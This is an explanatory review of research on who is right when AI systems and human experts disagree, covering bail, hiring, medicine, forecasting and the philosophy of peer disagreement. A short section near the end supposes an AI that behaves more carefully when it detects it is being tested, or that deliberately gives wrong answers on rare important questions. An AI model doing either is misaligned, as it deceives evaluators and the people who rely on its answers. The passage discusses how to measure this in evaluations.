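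Recorded outcomes don't always show who was right. Often only one of the two possible choices leaves an outcome to record. The choice can also change the outcome, for example when a doctor's warning leads a patient to get treatment that prevents the predicted illness. People sometimes override an algorithm because their aims differ from its designers', even if they agree with its prediction. Because unlikely events sometimes happen, a single outcome is weak evidence of whose estimate was better.

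The override studies in this section concern older tools, such as job tests and point-based risk scores. They are evidence of how well people choose when to overrule a prediction, but a newer AI might do better or worse against the same people.

### When only one choice leaves an outcome

When a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, researchers can check whether the defendant missed a court date or committed a new crime while free. They can't tell whether the judge was right to detain someone the algorithm would have released, because a detained defendant has no chance to do either. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

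*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges saw the recommendations and overrode 18% of them, releasing 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing. These detentions make up slightly more than half of the overrides, because the algorithm recommended release far more often. They have no recorded outcome.

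The results depend heavily on assumptions about the missing outcomes. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that no detained defendant would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. Leaving out the detained defendants would also mislead, because judges with any skill release the safer people at each risk score. The comparison would then test the algorithm on a safer group than the full set of defendants.

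Random assignment of cases helps with this problem, because lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were therefore known, and had an algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges' choices. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so their decisions were independent of it, but the study compares whole policies and doesn't count who was right in each disagreement.

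### Judges who depart from a risk score

Angelova and colleagues also relied on nearly random assignment. For all defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among those released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. They extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released, which is the rate the algorithm would have had if it released everyone below that score. They repeated the estimate for many scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

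Comparing a judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates prediction from preference. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference in misconduct comes from ranking defendants differently.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, about six of the 62 judges, did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

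The study doesn't report how often the algorithm was right when it disagreed with the judges, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The judges released 83% of defendants and the algorithm recommended releasing 84%, so the 18% override rate is a reasonable approximation of the disagreement rate at equal release rates. A misconduct rate 2.4 points higher among the 83% released means about two extra cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, and that the judges detained about two more people per 100 who would have done nothing wrong. The accuracy gap is therefore about four points, and by the identity the algorithm was right in about 61% of its disagreements with the judges. This figure is an average across judges, a large majority of whom were wrong in most of their disagreements with the algorithm, though a few were right in most.

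The estimate depends on extending trends beyond the data, although other ways of extending them gave similar results. It also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires, but they may have other motives. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

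The algorithm also influenced the judges' decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because it protected the judge from blame. The recorded overrides therefore undercount the disagreements, as they do in hospitals where radiologists can see the AI's output.

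Doctors also differ in how cautious they are. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese doctors' predictions of abnormal births with the recorded outcomes. Doctors with at least 300 cases wrongly flagged 24% of normal pregnancies on average, but some flagged almost every patient and others almost none. A doctor could therefore contradict the algorithm often without being any worse at telling risky pregnancies from safe ones.

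Feng and colleagues counted a doctor as worse than the algorithm only if the algorithm could find more abnormal births without more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms while finding as many. They also allowed for chance, because the typical doctor had only about 400 cases. By this standard, the algorithm was better than 46% of doctors. On separate data, replacing those doctors with the algorithm raised the detection rate for abnormal births by 46.6% and lowered the false alarm rate by 10.1%. The other 54% include doctors who were better than the algorithm and doctors with too few cases to tell.

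### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Employers face the selective labels problem too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an early version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and it increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a recruitment trade article, gives the sample as 300,000 hires.

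Hoffman and colleagues studied managers who could overrule a test of job applicants. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had overruled it because they knew something useful about an applicant, their hires should have been better.

Comparing whole groups of hires avoids the selective labels problem, but it can't show how often individual exceptions were right. A manager might have been right about one applicant in three and still have lowered the average. The comparison also relies on the applicant pools being as similar as they looked in the records.

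### The broken-leg argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than clinicians, also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for it to include.

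The argument doesn't show how often experts are right when they believe they have found such an exception. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

Angelova and colleagues summarise later studies of medical guidelines, which give mixed evidence on whether departures from them are justified. One found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

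The bail judges who did better than the algorithm based their overrides on different facts from those who did worse. Judges who did worse gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors in the case report, which predict a good deal. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone in a different case had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, judges who did worse placed more importance on characteristics such as race, while those who did better placed more on mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used.

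### Testing whether experts know something the records lack

An expert who is wrong in most disagreements with an algorithm can still have information that the algorithm lacks. In 2023, Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a test for such information, which requires the algorithm's inputs, the expert's judgements and the outcomes.

Researchers pair cases whose recorded facts are the same or nearly the same. An algorithm trained on those facts has to treat both cases in a pair alike, so an expert who correctly tells them apart must be using something else. They then swap the expert's two answers in randomly chosen pairs, measure the accuracy of the shuffled answers, and repeat this many times. If the expert's real answers are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert knows something that the records don't contain.

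Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and 200 of them need hospital treatment. The algorithm can only give each of them a 20% risk, so it sends them all home and is right 80% of the time. A doctor who talks to them admits 250, of whom 100 need treatment, and misses the other 100, so the doctor is right 75% of the time. The two disagree about the 250 patients the doctor admits, and the algorithm is right about 150 of them, or 60%.

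The algorithm is better on both measures, but the doctor's opinion is still informative: 40% of the patients the doctor would admit need treatment, compared with 13% of the rest. If researchers paired the patients at random, they could expect about 80 of the 500 pairs to have exactly one patient who needs treatment and exactly one whom the doctor would admit. The doctor would pick the right patient in about 65 of those pairs, compared with about 40 after random swapping, so the test would almost certainly detect the doctor's knowledge.

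In this example, a hospital that wants to admit anyone with at least a 30% risk should admit the patients the doctor flags, even though the doctor is wrong about most of them. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern in emergency department records. Doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding used information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall.

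When records contain many facts, few patients match exactly, so the test has to compare near-matches, and a recorded difference between two of them can be mistaken for the expert's private knowledge. A positive result also doesn't show which of the expert's objections are right.

Angelova and colleagues also trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts, then compared its accuracy with the judges' own. The better judges were more accurate than this algorithm, which suggests that they used relevant facts missing from its inputs. The worse judges were less accurate, so whatever else they considered seems to have made their decisions worse.

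### When two probabilities disagree

Forecasts avoid the selective labels problem, because an election has a winner whatever anyone predicted. But a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so accuracy when AI and experts disagree needs a different definition. Researchers can choose a margin in advance, such as 20 percentage points, and look only at questions where the AI's and the experts' forecasts differ by more than that.

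Researchers can count how often each forecast was closer to the outcome. The higher forecast is closer if the event happens, and the lower one if it doesn't. They can also compare average Brier scores on the same questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

A forecaster can be closer to the outcome than the market more often and still have a worse expected Brier score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and a forecaster predicts 90%. The forecaster will be closer 60% of the time, but has the worse expected score (0.33 against 0.25) because 90% is much too confident. Conversely, suppose the market implies 10%, an AI predicts 35%, and the true chance is 35%.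 The AI will be closer only 35% of the time, but has the better expected score (0.23 against 0.29).

When an AI disagrees with a market, how often the AI comes closer to the outcome should be compared with the rate the market's own probabilities imply, not with 50%. If a market gives an event a 10% chance and an AI gives it a higher one, the AI will be closer only if the event happens, which should be about one time in ten if the market is right. Being closer two times in ten would be evidence that the AI's forecasts contained information the market's lacked.

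The choice of margin also matters, because a 20-point margin would exclude a disagreement between 1% and 10%, which could be very important to an insurer. Average Brier scores give rare events little weight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the rest scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, which looks better because it is lower.

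### Language models against markets and crowds

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is the clearest source of results for large disagreements. In the study, ten language models forecast 150 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events, five times during each market's life. The models could search the web, with results limited by date, but could not see the market price. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten, differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 forecasts.

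The table shows how often it was closer to the outcome. The fourth column gives the range expected if the market prices were accurate.

| Market's probability | Large disagreements | Claude closer | Expected if prices were accurate | Claude's Brier score against the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 81% | 40% to 60% | 48% lower (better) |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65% | 30% to 70% | 17% lower (better) |
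| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 102 | not reported | 10% to 80% | not reported |
| Under 10%, or over 90% | 81 | 20% | under 10% | 72% higher (worse) |

Claude's forecasts were usually closer to the outcome than the market's when the market was unsure, but they were usually further away, with a much worse Brier score, when the market was nearly certain. In 16 of those 81 nearly certain cases, the outcome that the market had considered very unlikely happened, which is at least twice as often as the prices implied. Claude seems to have had some ability to identify where the market was too confident, but to have overcorrected heavily.

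Lee and colleagues leave out the 102 disagreements in the third row, so Claude's overall rate could be from 35% to 68%. They also give no confidence intervals. If the 68 forecasts in the first row were independent, the interval around the 81% would be about 70% to 88%, but the true interval is wider because the same market can appear up to five times.

Claude's average score was better than the market's just after a market opened and much worse just before it closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect the views of only a few traders. But the questions only had to be settled after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, and some markets had opened months earlier. A model could therefore have had an advantage from learning during training about events that traders at the first checkpoint did not yet know about.

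*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the last market price before that model's training cutoff, because a model that can't search for news would be at a disadvantage against a later price and have an unfair advantage over an earlier one. In the paper's initial test of 208 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 63.5% of cases, but they were too extreme. Its Brier score was 0.273, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

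#### Combining the forecasts

When two forecasts disagree, combining them is often better than choosing one. Suppose a market repeatedly gives events a 70% chance while an AI gives them 40%, and 60% of them happen. The market is closer 60% of the time and has the better Brier score (0.25 against 0.28). But a forecast of 60%, one third of the way from the market to the AI, scores 0.24, which is better than either.

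Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule that an AI's forecast can improve an existing one whenever the difference between the two is correlated with the existing forecast's error. The best weight for the AI's forecast is minus the average product of the difference (AI forecast minus existing forecast) and the error (existing forecast minus outcome), divided by the average squared difference. In the example, that is 0.03/0.09, or one third. The weight doesn't depend directly on whether the AI is more accurate overall.

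One test used 4,974 settled questions, most of them from betting markets and forecasting crowds. The best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Even so, combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but not distinguishable from zero. The models were fairly small and could not search the web, so stronger ones might add more.

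The models added most where few people had forecast. Their combined weight was about 20% in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved the value it added. A model's past record gave some indication of when it would beat the existing forecast, but its stated confidence predicted this no better than chance.

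*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar result for a stronger system, whose forecasts are slightly less accurate than market prices on heavily traded markets. The best combination of the two gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. On another set of questions, where the AI was more accurate than the market, adding the market price didn't help.

Shared errors limit the gain here too, and measurements of them vary widely. Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.216 between GPT-5's errors and people's when both predicted the results of social science experiments, but 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The higher figure may be unreliable. They report an average squared error of 0.514 for the human forecasters on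 ForecastBench, about twice that of someone who always answers 50%, which may point to a problem with the data.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared language models' forecasts of earnings per share, based on company filings, with those of professional analysts. Two forecasts of an exact amount are rarely identical, so the share of cases in which a model came closer than the median analyst is almost a measure of its accuracy when the two disagree. Among the models given the analysts' consensus, only one came closer more than half the time (52.5%). Giving models the consensus raised the share of their forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but it also moved their forecasts further, on average, from the earnings companies eventually reported.

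## Applying a measured rate to a new disagreement

The rates in earlier sections describe groups of past disagreements. Anyone who wants to know the chance that the AI is right in a new disagreement has to decide which group the new case belongs to. Philosophers have argued over a similar problem, usually for disagreements between two people.

### Elga's rule

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned beforehand to being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. "Beforehand" means before you thought the question through and before you learned the adviser's view. He would have you use this probability, not the adviser's general ability. In his example, a friend who is normally your equal can't think straight in hot weather, and you would expect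 her to be wrong in 80% of the disagreements that arise on hot days. If the two of you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

Accuracy in disagreement estimates the number this rule requires, provided that it was measured on disagreements in similar circumstances. Elga doesn't explain how to find the number. He calls the rating of forecasters, dentists or mathematics professors a huge question that differs from field to field, and sets it aside.

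Elga defends the rule by showing what would follow without it. Suppose two people who regard each other as equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they differed, then after 100 disagreements that person could be more than 99.99% sure of having been right in most of them. He compares this to checking your eyesight by looking at a wall and confirming that it is the colour it looks. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping.

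Institutions can make the same mistake. The Taipei study of rib fractures counted every disagreement as an AI error. A hospital that took this count as evidence that its radiologists were better than the AI would be bootstrapping, and so would a company that assumed its own AI was right in every disagreement.

In a well-known objection to Elga's rule, two friends divide the cost of a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend surely doesn't have to treat both answers as equally likely. Elga agrees, and argues that his rule leads to the same conclusion. Finding the other answer absurd is one of the circumstances of the disagreement, and most people would expect beforehand to be right when the other answer looks absurd to them. But if the second friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such disagreements, then 50%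 is the right figure.

The same reasoning applies to an expert who finds an AI's answer ridiculous. That reaction is evidence against the answer only to the extent that similar reactions have proved right in the past. A hospital could measure this by asking doctors to record how implausible they find the AI's answer before anyone knows the outcome.

The circumstances must not include the disputed reasoning. For an argument over a multiplication problem, Elga allows facts such as how much scratch paper each person had, how much coffee they had drunk and whether the problem involved carrying many 1s. He excludes the steps that led to each answer, because judging them means working through the problem again, so the estimate would no longer be independent of the dispute. If people could include their own reasoning, an expert could always lower the AI's estimated chance of being right by citing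 the argument that the AI's answer contradicts.

Experts often settled on an answer years before the AI existed, so they have no opinion of the AI that predates their answer. Elga proposes that they set aside their reasoning on the disputed question and estimate how often the AI would be right, given everything else they know about it.

### Kelly's objection, and reasoning that people can check

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If two equally able people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, the one who judged it correctly can reasonably keep their view, and the other should change theirs. A person can believe that a colleague made a mistake this time without believing that the colleague is a worse judge, just as one of two equally good chess players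 can win a game.

Kelly also argues that the original evidence still counts after the disagreement is discovered. If that evidence favoured one answer and the two opposing opinions cancel out, the total evidence still favours that answer. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, adds that simply giving both opinions equal weight could make badly reasoned beliefs reasonable merely because people held them. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* responds to Kelly and maintains that something close to equal weight is correct.

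Kelly's position is hard to apply in practice because an expert who has misjudged the evidence may feel as sure as one who has judged it well. Kelly accepts that people are very fallible about what their evidence supports. His account can explain which side is being reasonable, but it doesn't help either side find out which one it is, and it is even less help to a patient or manager who can't assess the evidence.

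Kelly and Elga give similar advice when nobody can check how the AI reached its answer. Kelly agrees that a person should defer to someone who has evidence they lack, because the other person's belief then serves as a proxy for that evidence. A radiologist can look at a scan again but can't see why the AI rated it suspicious, so the AI's record in similar disagreements is the best available guide to how much weight to give its rating.

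If people can check the AI's reasoning, the result of the check matters more than the AI's past accuracy in disagreements. Kelly compares this to car insurance. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly, but an insurer that knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would learn nothing more from her age. Similarly, an AI's 29% accuracy in disagreements is little help in judging a proof that a formal checker has verified or a software fault that anyone can reproduce. Elga's rule allows for such checks because it covers only how far the disagreement itself should change someone's view.

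The two views differ most when an expert reads the AI's argument and is not persuaded. For Kelly, it matters whether the expert was right to reject the argument. Elga's rule treats the rejection as another circumstance whose value can be measured. In the German mammography study, 204 of the 1,077 alerts that radiologists accepted (19%) led to a cancer diagnosis. Follow-up of the rejected alerts will show how much a radiologist's rejection should lower confidence in the AI.

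Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a track record is a "global argument" that does not apply to a specific disagreement. This is a fair criticism of overall accuracy, but it is less convincing against a record of similar disagreements. Such a record can show how often the AI's answers have been right in similar cases, even though it can't explain why the AI gave a particular answer.

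### Choosing the circumstances

Applying Elga's rule to data means sorting past disagreements by circumstances known before the outcome. The useful circumstances are those that changed the rate in earlier studies: the field, the difficulty of the question, the direction of the disagreement and the AI's confidence. The number of experts and whether they answered independently also matter. Elga thinks that 99 equally good judges who reach the opposite conclusion should overwhelm one person's view, but only if they reached it independently.

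Researchers should choose the circumstances they will use to group disagreements before they know which grouping favours the AI, just as they should define a disagreement in advance. They also need an outside measure of a question's difficulty, such as whether other experts have split on it, because an expert who is losing an argument may decide that the question was unusually hard.

Each additional circumstance used to match cases leaves fewer past cases to learn from. If a hospital sorts 400 settled disagreements by five yes-or-no circumstances, it gets 32 groups averaging about 12 disagreements each. If the AI was right in six of the 12 in one group, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 25% to 75%, which is too wide to be much help in judging a new disagreement.

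The usual solution is to combine the small group's result with the rate in a larger group that contains it:

pooled estimate = (AI right in the small group + k × rate in the larger group) / (disagreements in the small group + k)

Here k is the number of disagreements that the larger group's rate counts for. The two rates get equal weight when the small group has k cases, and the small group's own rate gets more weight as its cases increase. If similar groups have very different rates, k should be small. A k of 10 is reasonable if the smaller groups' true rates typically differ from the larger group's by about 12 to 15 percentage points.

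### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has settled 400 disagreements between its radiologists and an AI that looks for fractures. Today the AI reports a fracture with more than 90% confidence, but two radiologists who read the X-ray separately found none. The numbers are invented.

| Past disagreements | Number | AI right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 120 (30%) | 26% to 35% |
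| Only the AI reported a fracture | 250 | 50 (20%) | 16% to 25% |
| Same, and the AI was over 90% confident | 60 | 24 (40%) | 29% to 53% |
| Same, and a second radiologist had independently found no fracture | 8 | 1 (13%) | 2% to 47% |

The bottom row fits today's case best, but eight disagreements are too few to rely on. With a k of 10, combining the group of 60 with the 20% above it gives (24 + 2) / 70, or 37%. Combining the group of eight with that 37% gives (1 + 3.7) / 18, or 26%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 50%. A k of 5 would give 22% and a k of 20 would give 29%, so the choice of k matters less here than the lack of data.

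The estimate is close to the hospital's overall 30% only because the adjustments happened to roughly cancel out. The direction of the disagreement lowered it, the AI's confidence raised it, and the second radiologist's reading lowered it again. If only one radiologist had read today's X-ray, the estimate would have been close to 37%.

### Belief and action

The radiologists in this example should believe that the AI is probably wrong. Whether they should act on its warning is a separate question, because a missed fracture may do far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Let p be the chance that the AI is right. Ignoring the AI does harm only if it is right, so the expected cost is p times the cost of wrongly ignoring it. Following the AI does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of wrongly following it. Following it is therefore better when

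p > cost of wrongly following / (cost of wrongly following + cost of wrongly ignoring)

If a missed fracture is ten times as bad as an unnecessary CT scan, the hospital should order the scan when the chance of a fracture is above 1/11, or about 9%. Here the chance is 26%, so it should order the scan. Scanning 100 such patients would mean about 74 unnecessary scans, while ignoring the AI would mean about 26 missed fractures, which are as bad as 260 unnecessary scans.

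If the radiologists report a fracture and the AI does not, wrongly following the AI would mean missing a fracture, the worse error. The threshold for following it therefore becomes 10/11, or 91%. In the invented data, the AI was right in 70 of these 150 disagreements, or 47%. That is more than twice its rate when it alone reported a fracture, but the hospital should still go with the radiologists.

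Checking an AI's answer and following it can also do different amounts of harm. Suppose the AI's finding would normally lead to an operation, but a scan can settle whether the finding is right. The scan does 1 unit of harm either way, an unnecessary operation does 5, and missing a real finding does 10. If the AI has a 26% chance of being right, the expected harm is 2.6 from ignoring it, 1 from scanning and 3.7 from operating at once. Scanning is the best choice whenever the AI's chance of being right is between 10% and 80%, so the hospital doesn't need a precise estimate.

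A quick check can be worth doing even when the rate is very low. In the Dutch review of chest X-rays, only one flag in about 150 led to a useful correction, but a reviewer needed about three seconds to look at each one.

Some disagreements remain even when both sides accept the same probabilities. Pozzi and colleagues describe an imaginary 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor recommends close monitoring without drugs. The AI's advice guards against the clot, and the doctor's guards against bleeding. Accuracy in disagreement can't settle how much the patient should fear each outcome. The doctor might also choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither side first proposed.

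### Rules for handling disagreements

Most of the proposals that Pozzi and colleagues review settle disagreements by choosing in advance whom to trust. Some writers would have clinicians defer to the AI. One argument is that the AI has probably learned from several expert clinicians, though it may also have learned their shared mistakes. Official guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, require that people be able to override an AI but do not specify when they should. Overriding can also do harm, as in Pozzi and colleagues' example of a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. Guidelines could use a measured rate and a cost threshold to specify when people should override an AI.

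#### A second physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement." If an AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, another physician gives an opinion, and if the AI agrees, no further step is necessary. They argue that two doctors can settle a disagreement by giving and challenging reasons, which an AI can't do. In their view, software that lists the features behind an AI's answer doesn't solve this, because the doctor still has to interpret the list. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. However good that colleague's record was, they would not let the first doctor simply adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

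The rule makes clear who is responsible, but it may not make the diagnosis more accurate. In the 1,000 invented cases, a second physician would have to settle more than 71% of the disagreements correctly to do better than always siding with the expert. Independent tie-breakers in the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice* did only about as well as always siding with the AI. The second physician should give an opinion before hearing the first physician's reasons.

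Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion can delay urgent treatment, and that the second physician may recommend a third option and add to the confusion. They also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. If the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement may make the doctor more confident in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whom they cite, call this "false confirmation". In the invented table, the rule would never send the ten shared errors to a second physician.

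A second opinion also doesn't settle whether to investigate further. In the fracture example, a scan was still worth ordering after two radiologists had contradicted the AI.

#### Sending cases where the AI is unsure to people

Another approach uses only the AI's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which untrained participants judged whether statements were true. The AI's probabilities were calibrated, meaning about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its probability made more mistakes than the AI would have made alone. The best policy was to let the AI decide those statements and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

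Agarwal and colleagues used a first round of the experiment to predict how accurate five such policies would be, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result in a second round. They found that participants ignored good advice mainly because they overrated their own information. In the radiology experiment described earlier, the researchers, including two of the same economists, had instead attributed this to too little trust in the AI.

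Under this policy, nobody asks the person about the cases that the AI decides, so any disagreement is missed. But when a well-calibrated AI is 95% sure and is contradicted by an expert who is 98% accurate and whose errors are independent of the AI's, the AI has only a 28% chance of being right. Agarwal and colleagues found little benefit from also collecting people's own judgements, but their participants were not experts, and a specialist's disagreement could be much more useful.

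#### Asking people about what the AI can't predict

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, question whether disagreement is a good reason to call in a person. They divided the peer review of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and the researchers looked for the three on which a human's opinion would most improve a prediction of the paper's overall score. Human opinions on those three predicted the score almost as accurately as human opinions on all ten. Choosing aspects by how much the AI and the reviewers disagreed worked substantially worse.

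An AI that always scores papers one point too high disagrees with reviewers constantly, but subtracting a point corrects this. Human opinions add the most when they vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict and that variation affects the decision. The study's human scores came from software that read the published reviews, so Tan and colleagues warn that its results are probably too optimistic.

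The same idea applies to yes-or-no disputes. The AI in the Greifswald study sometimes mistook the edge of the shoulder blade for a fracture. A hospital that knows this can dismiss such an alert after a quick look and save its second opinions for disagreements it can't explain.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every disagreement, because the two sides may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or want different things for the patient. They suggest other responses, such as repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. They are right about this, but where the disagreement is about a fact, clinicians could still use a record of similar disagreements to tell which of these responses is worthwhile.

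### When the figure stops applying

A measured rate describes one version of an AI, one group of experts and one mix of cases. If any of these changes, the rate may change too.

#### A new version of the AI

Suppose an update halves the AI's errors in the 1,000 invented cases, both where it erred alone and where the expert erred too. It now makes 25 errors on cases that the expert gets right and is right on 25 of the 30 that the expert gets wrong, so its accuracy in disagreement rises from 29% to 50%. Halving its errors again would raise that accuracy to 69%. Someone still using the old 29% would then trust the expert over the AI when they disagreed, even though the AI would be right more often.

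Testing the new version only on the old disagreements would not give a fair rate either. It could show which old mistakes the update had fixed, but it would miss any new mistakes on cases where the old version and the expert agreed. Researchers have to run the new version on the whole set, and preferably on new cases that can't have been in its training data. Until they have enough new disagreements, they can use the pooling formula with a small k and the old version's rate in place of the larger group's.

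Gradual changes are easier to deal with. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI's probabilities as the cases change, provided they keep collecting correct answers.

#### Experts who have seen the AI's answers

Experts who start to see the AI's answers will adopt some of them. Suppose that in the 1,000 invented cases, the experts accept the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. Of the original 70 disagreements, 53 remain, and the AI is right in eight of them, or 15%. The experts' accuracy has risen from 97% to 97.7%, and the AI hasn't changed.

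An expert who rejects the AI's answer after seeing it and then applies the old 29% therefore gives the AI too much credit. The lower rate would be just as misleading for an expert who hasn't seen the AI's answer yet. Hospitals can avoid both mistakes by recording each expert's first and final answers and measuring a separate rate for each.

The experts' first answers may also get worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, although this had little effect on the quality of their own information. Kempt and Nagel expect doctors to keep their skills under the rule of disagreement, since doctors would still make the first diagnosis. Hospitals could test this by having experts judge a random sample of cases without the AI.

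#### An AI that detects tests

A rate from a formal test may be too high if the AI can tell it is being tested and answers more carefully. Under Elga's rule, the relevant rate is then the one for disagreements in ordinary use, which the test doesn't measure. Researchers can instead pick cases from ordinary use after the AI has answered them, and settle those disagreements with the same reference standard.

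If the AI were right in about 60% of disagreements in tests but 40% in ordinary use, a comparison of roughly 100 disagreements from each setting would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a five-point drop would take about 1,600 from each. The comparison would probably not detect an AI that gave deliberately wrong answers only on a few rare and important questions, because its average accuracy would hardly change.

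#### Harder questions, and questions nobody can check

An AI that is right in half of its easy disagreements with experts and a fifth of its hard ones could do even worse on questions harder than any in the test. It could also do better, if the experts reach the limit of their skill before the AI does. To test such an extrapolation, researchers can use the AI's rate on the easier questions to predict its rate on the hardest ones they have tested, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. If the prediction is off by 20 points, they should expect errors at least that large on harder questions. Even errors of that size may not affect the decision. If the threshold for acting is 9% and the plausible rates run from 15% to 60%, every plausible rate is above the threshold.

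A record is hardest to apply when nobody can check the answers. Elga considers two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible and about related matters, such as whether humans have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related matters, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Elga argues that if Ann also sets all the related questions aside, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's reliability on the subject. Beth's skill at mathematics would not help Ann form one, because they also disagree about how well that skill predicts good moral judgement.

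An AI that contradicts experts on a question like this is in Beth's position. If the same experts grade its answers to related questions, they will count its other disagreements with them as mistakes, so its measured rate will be low whether or not the AI is right. A good record in mathematics or radiology doesn't establish that it would be right about ethics either.

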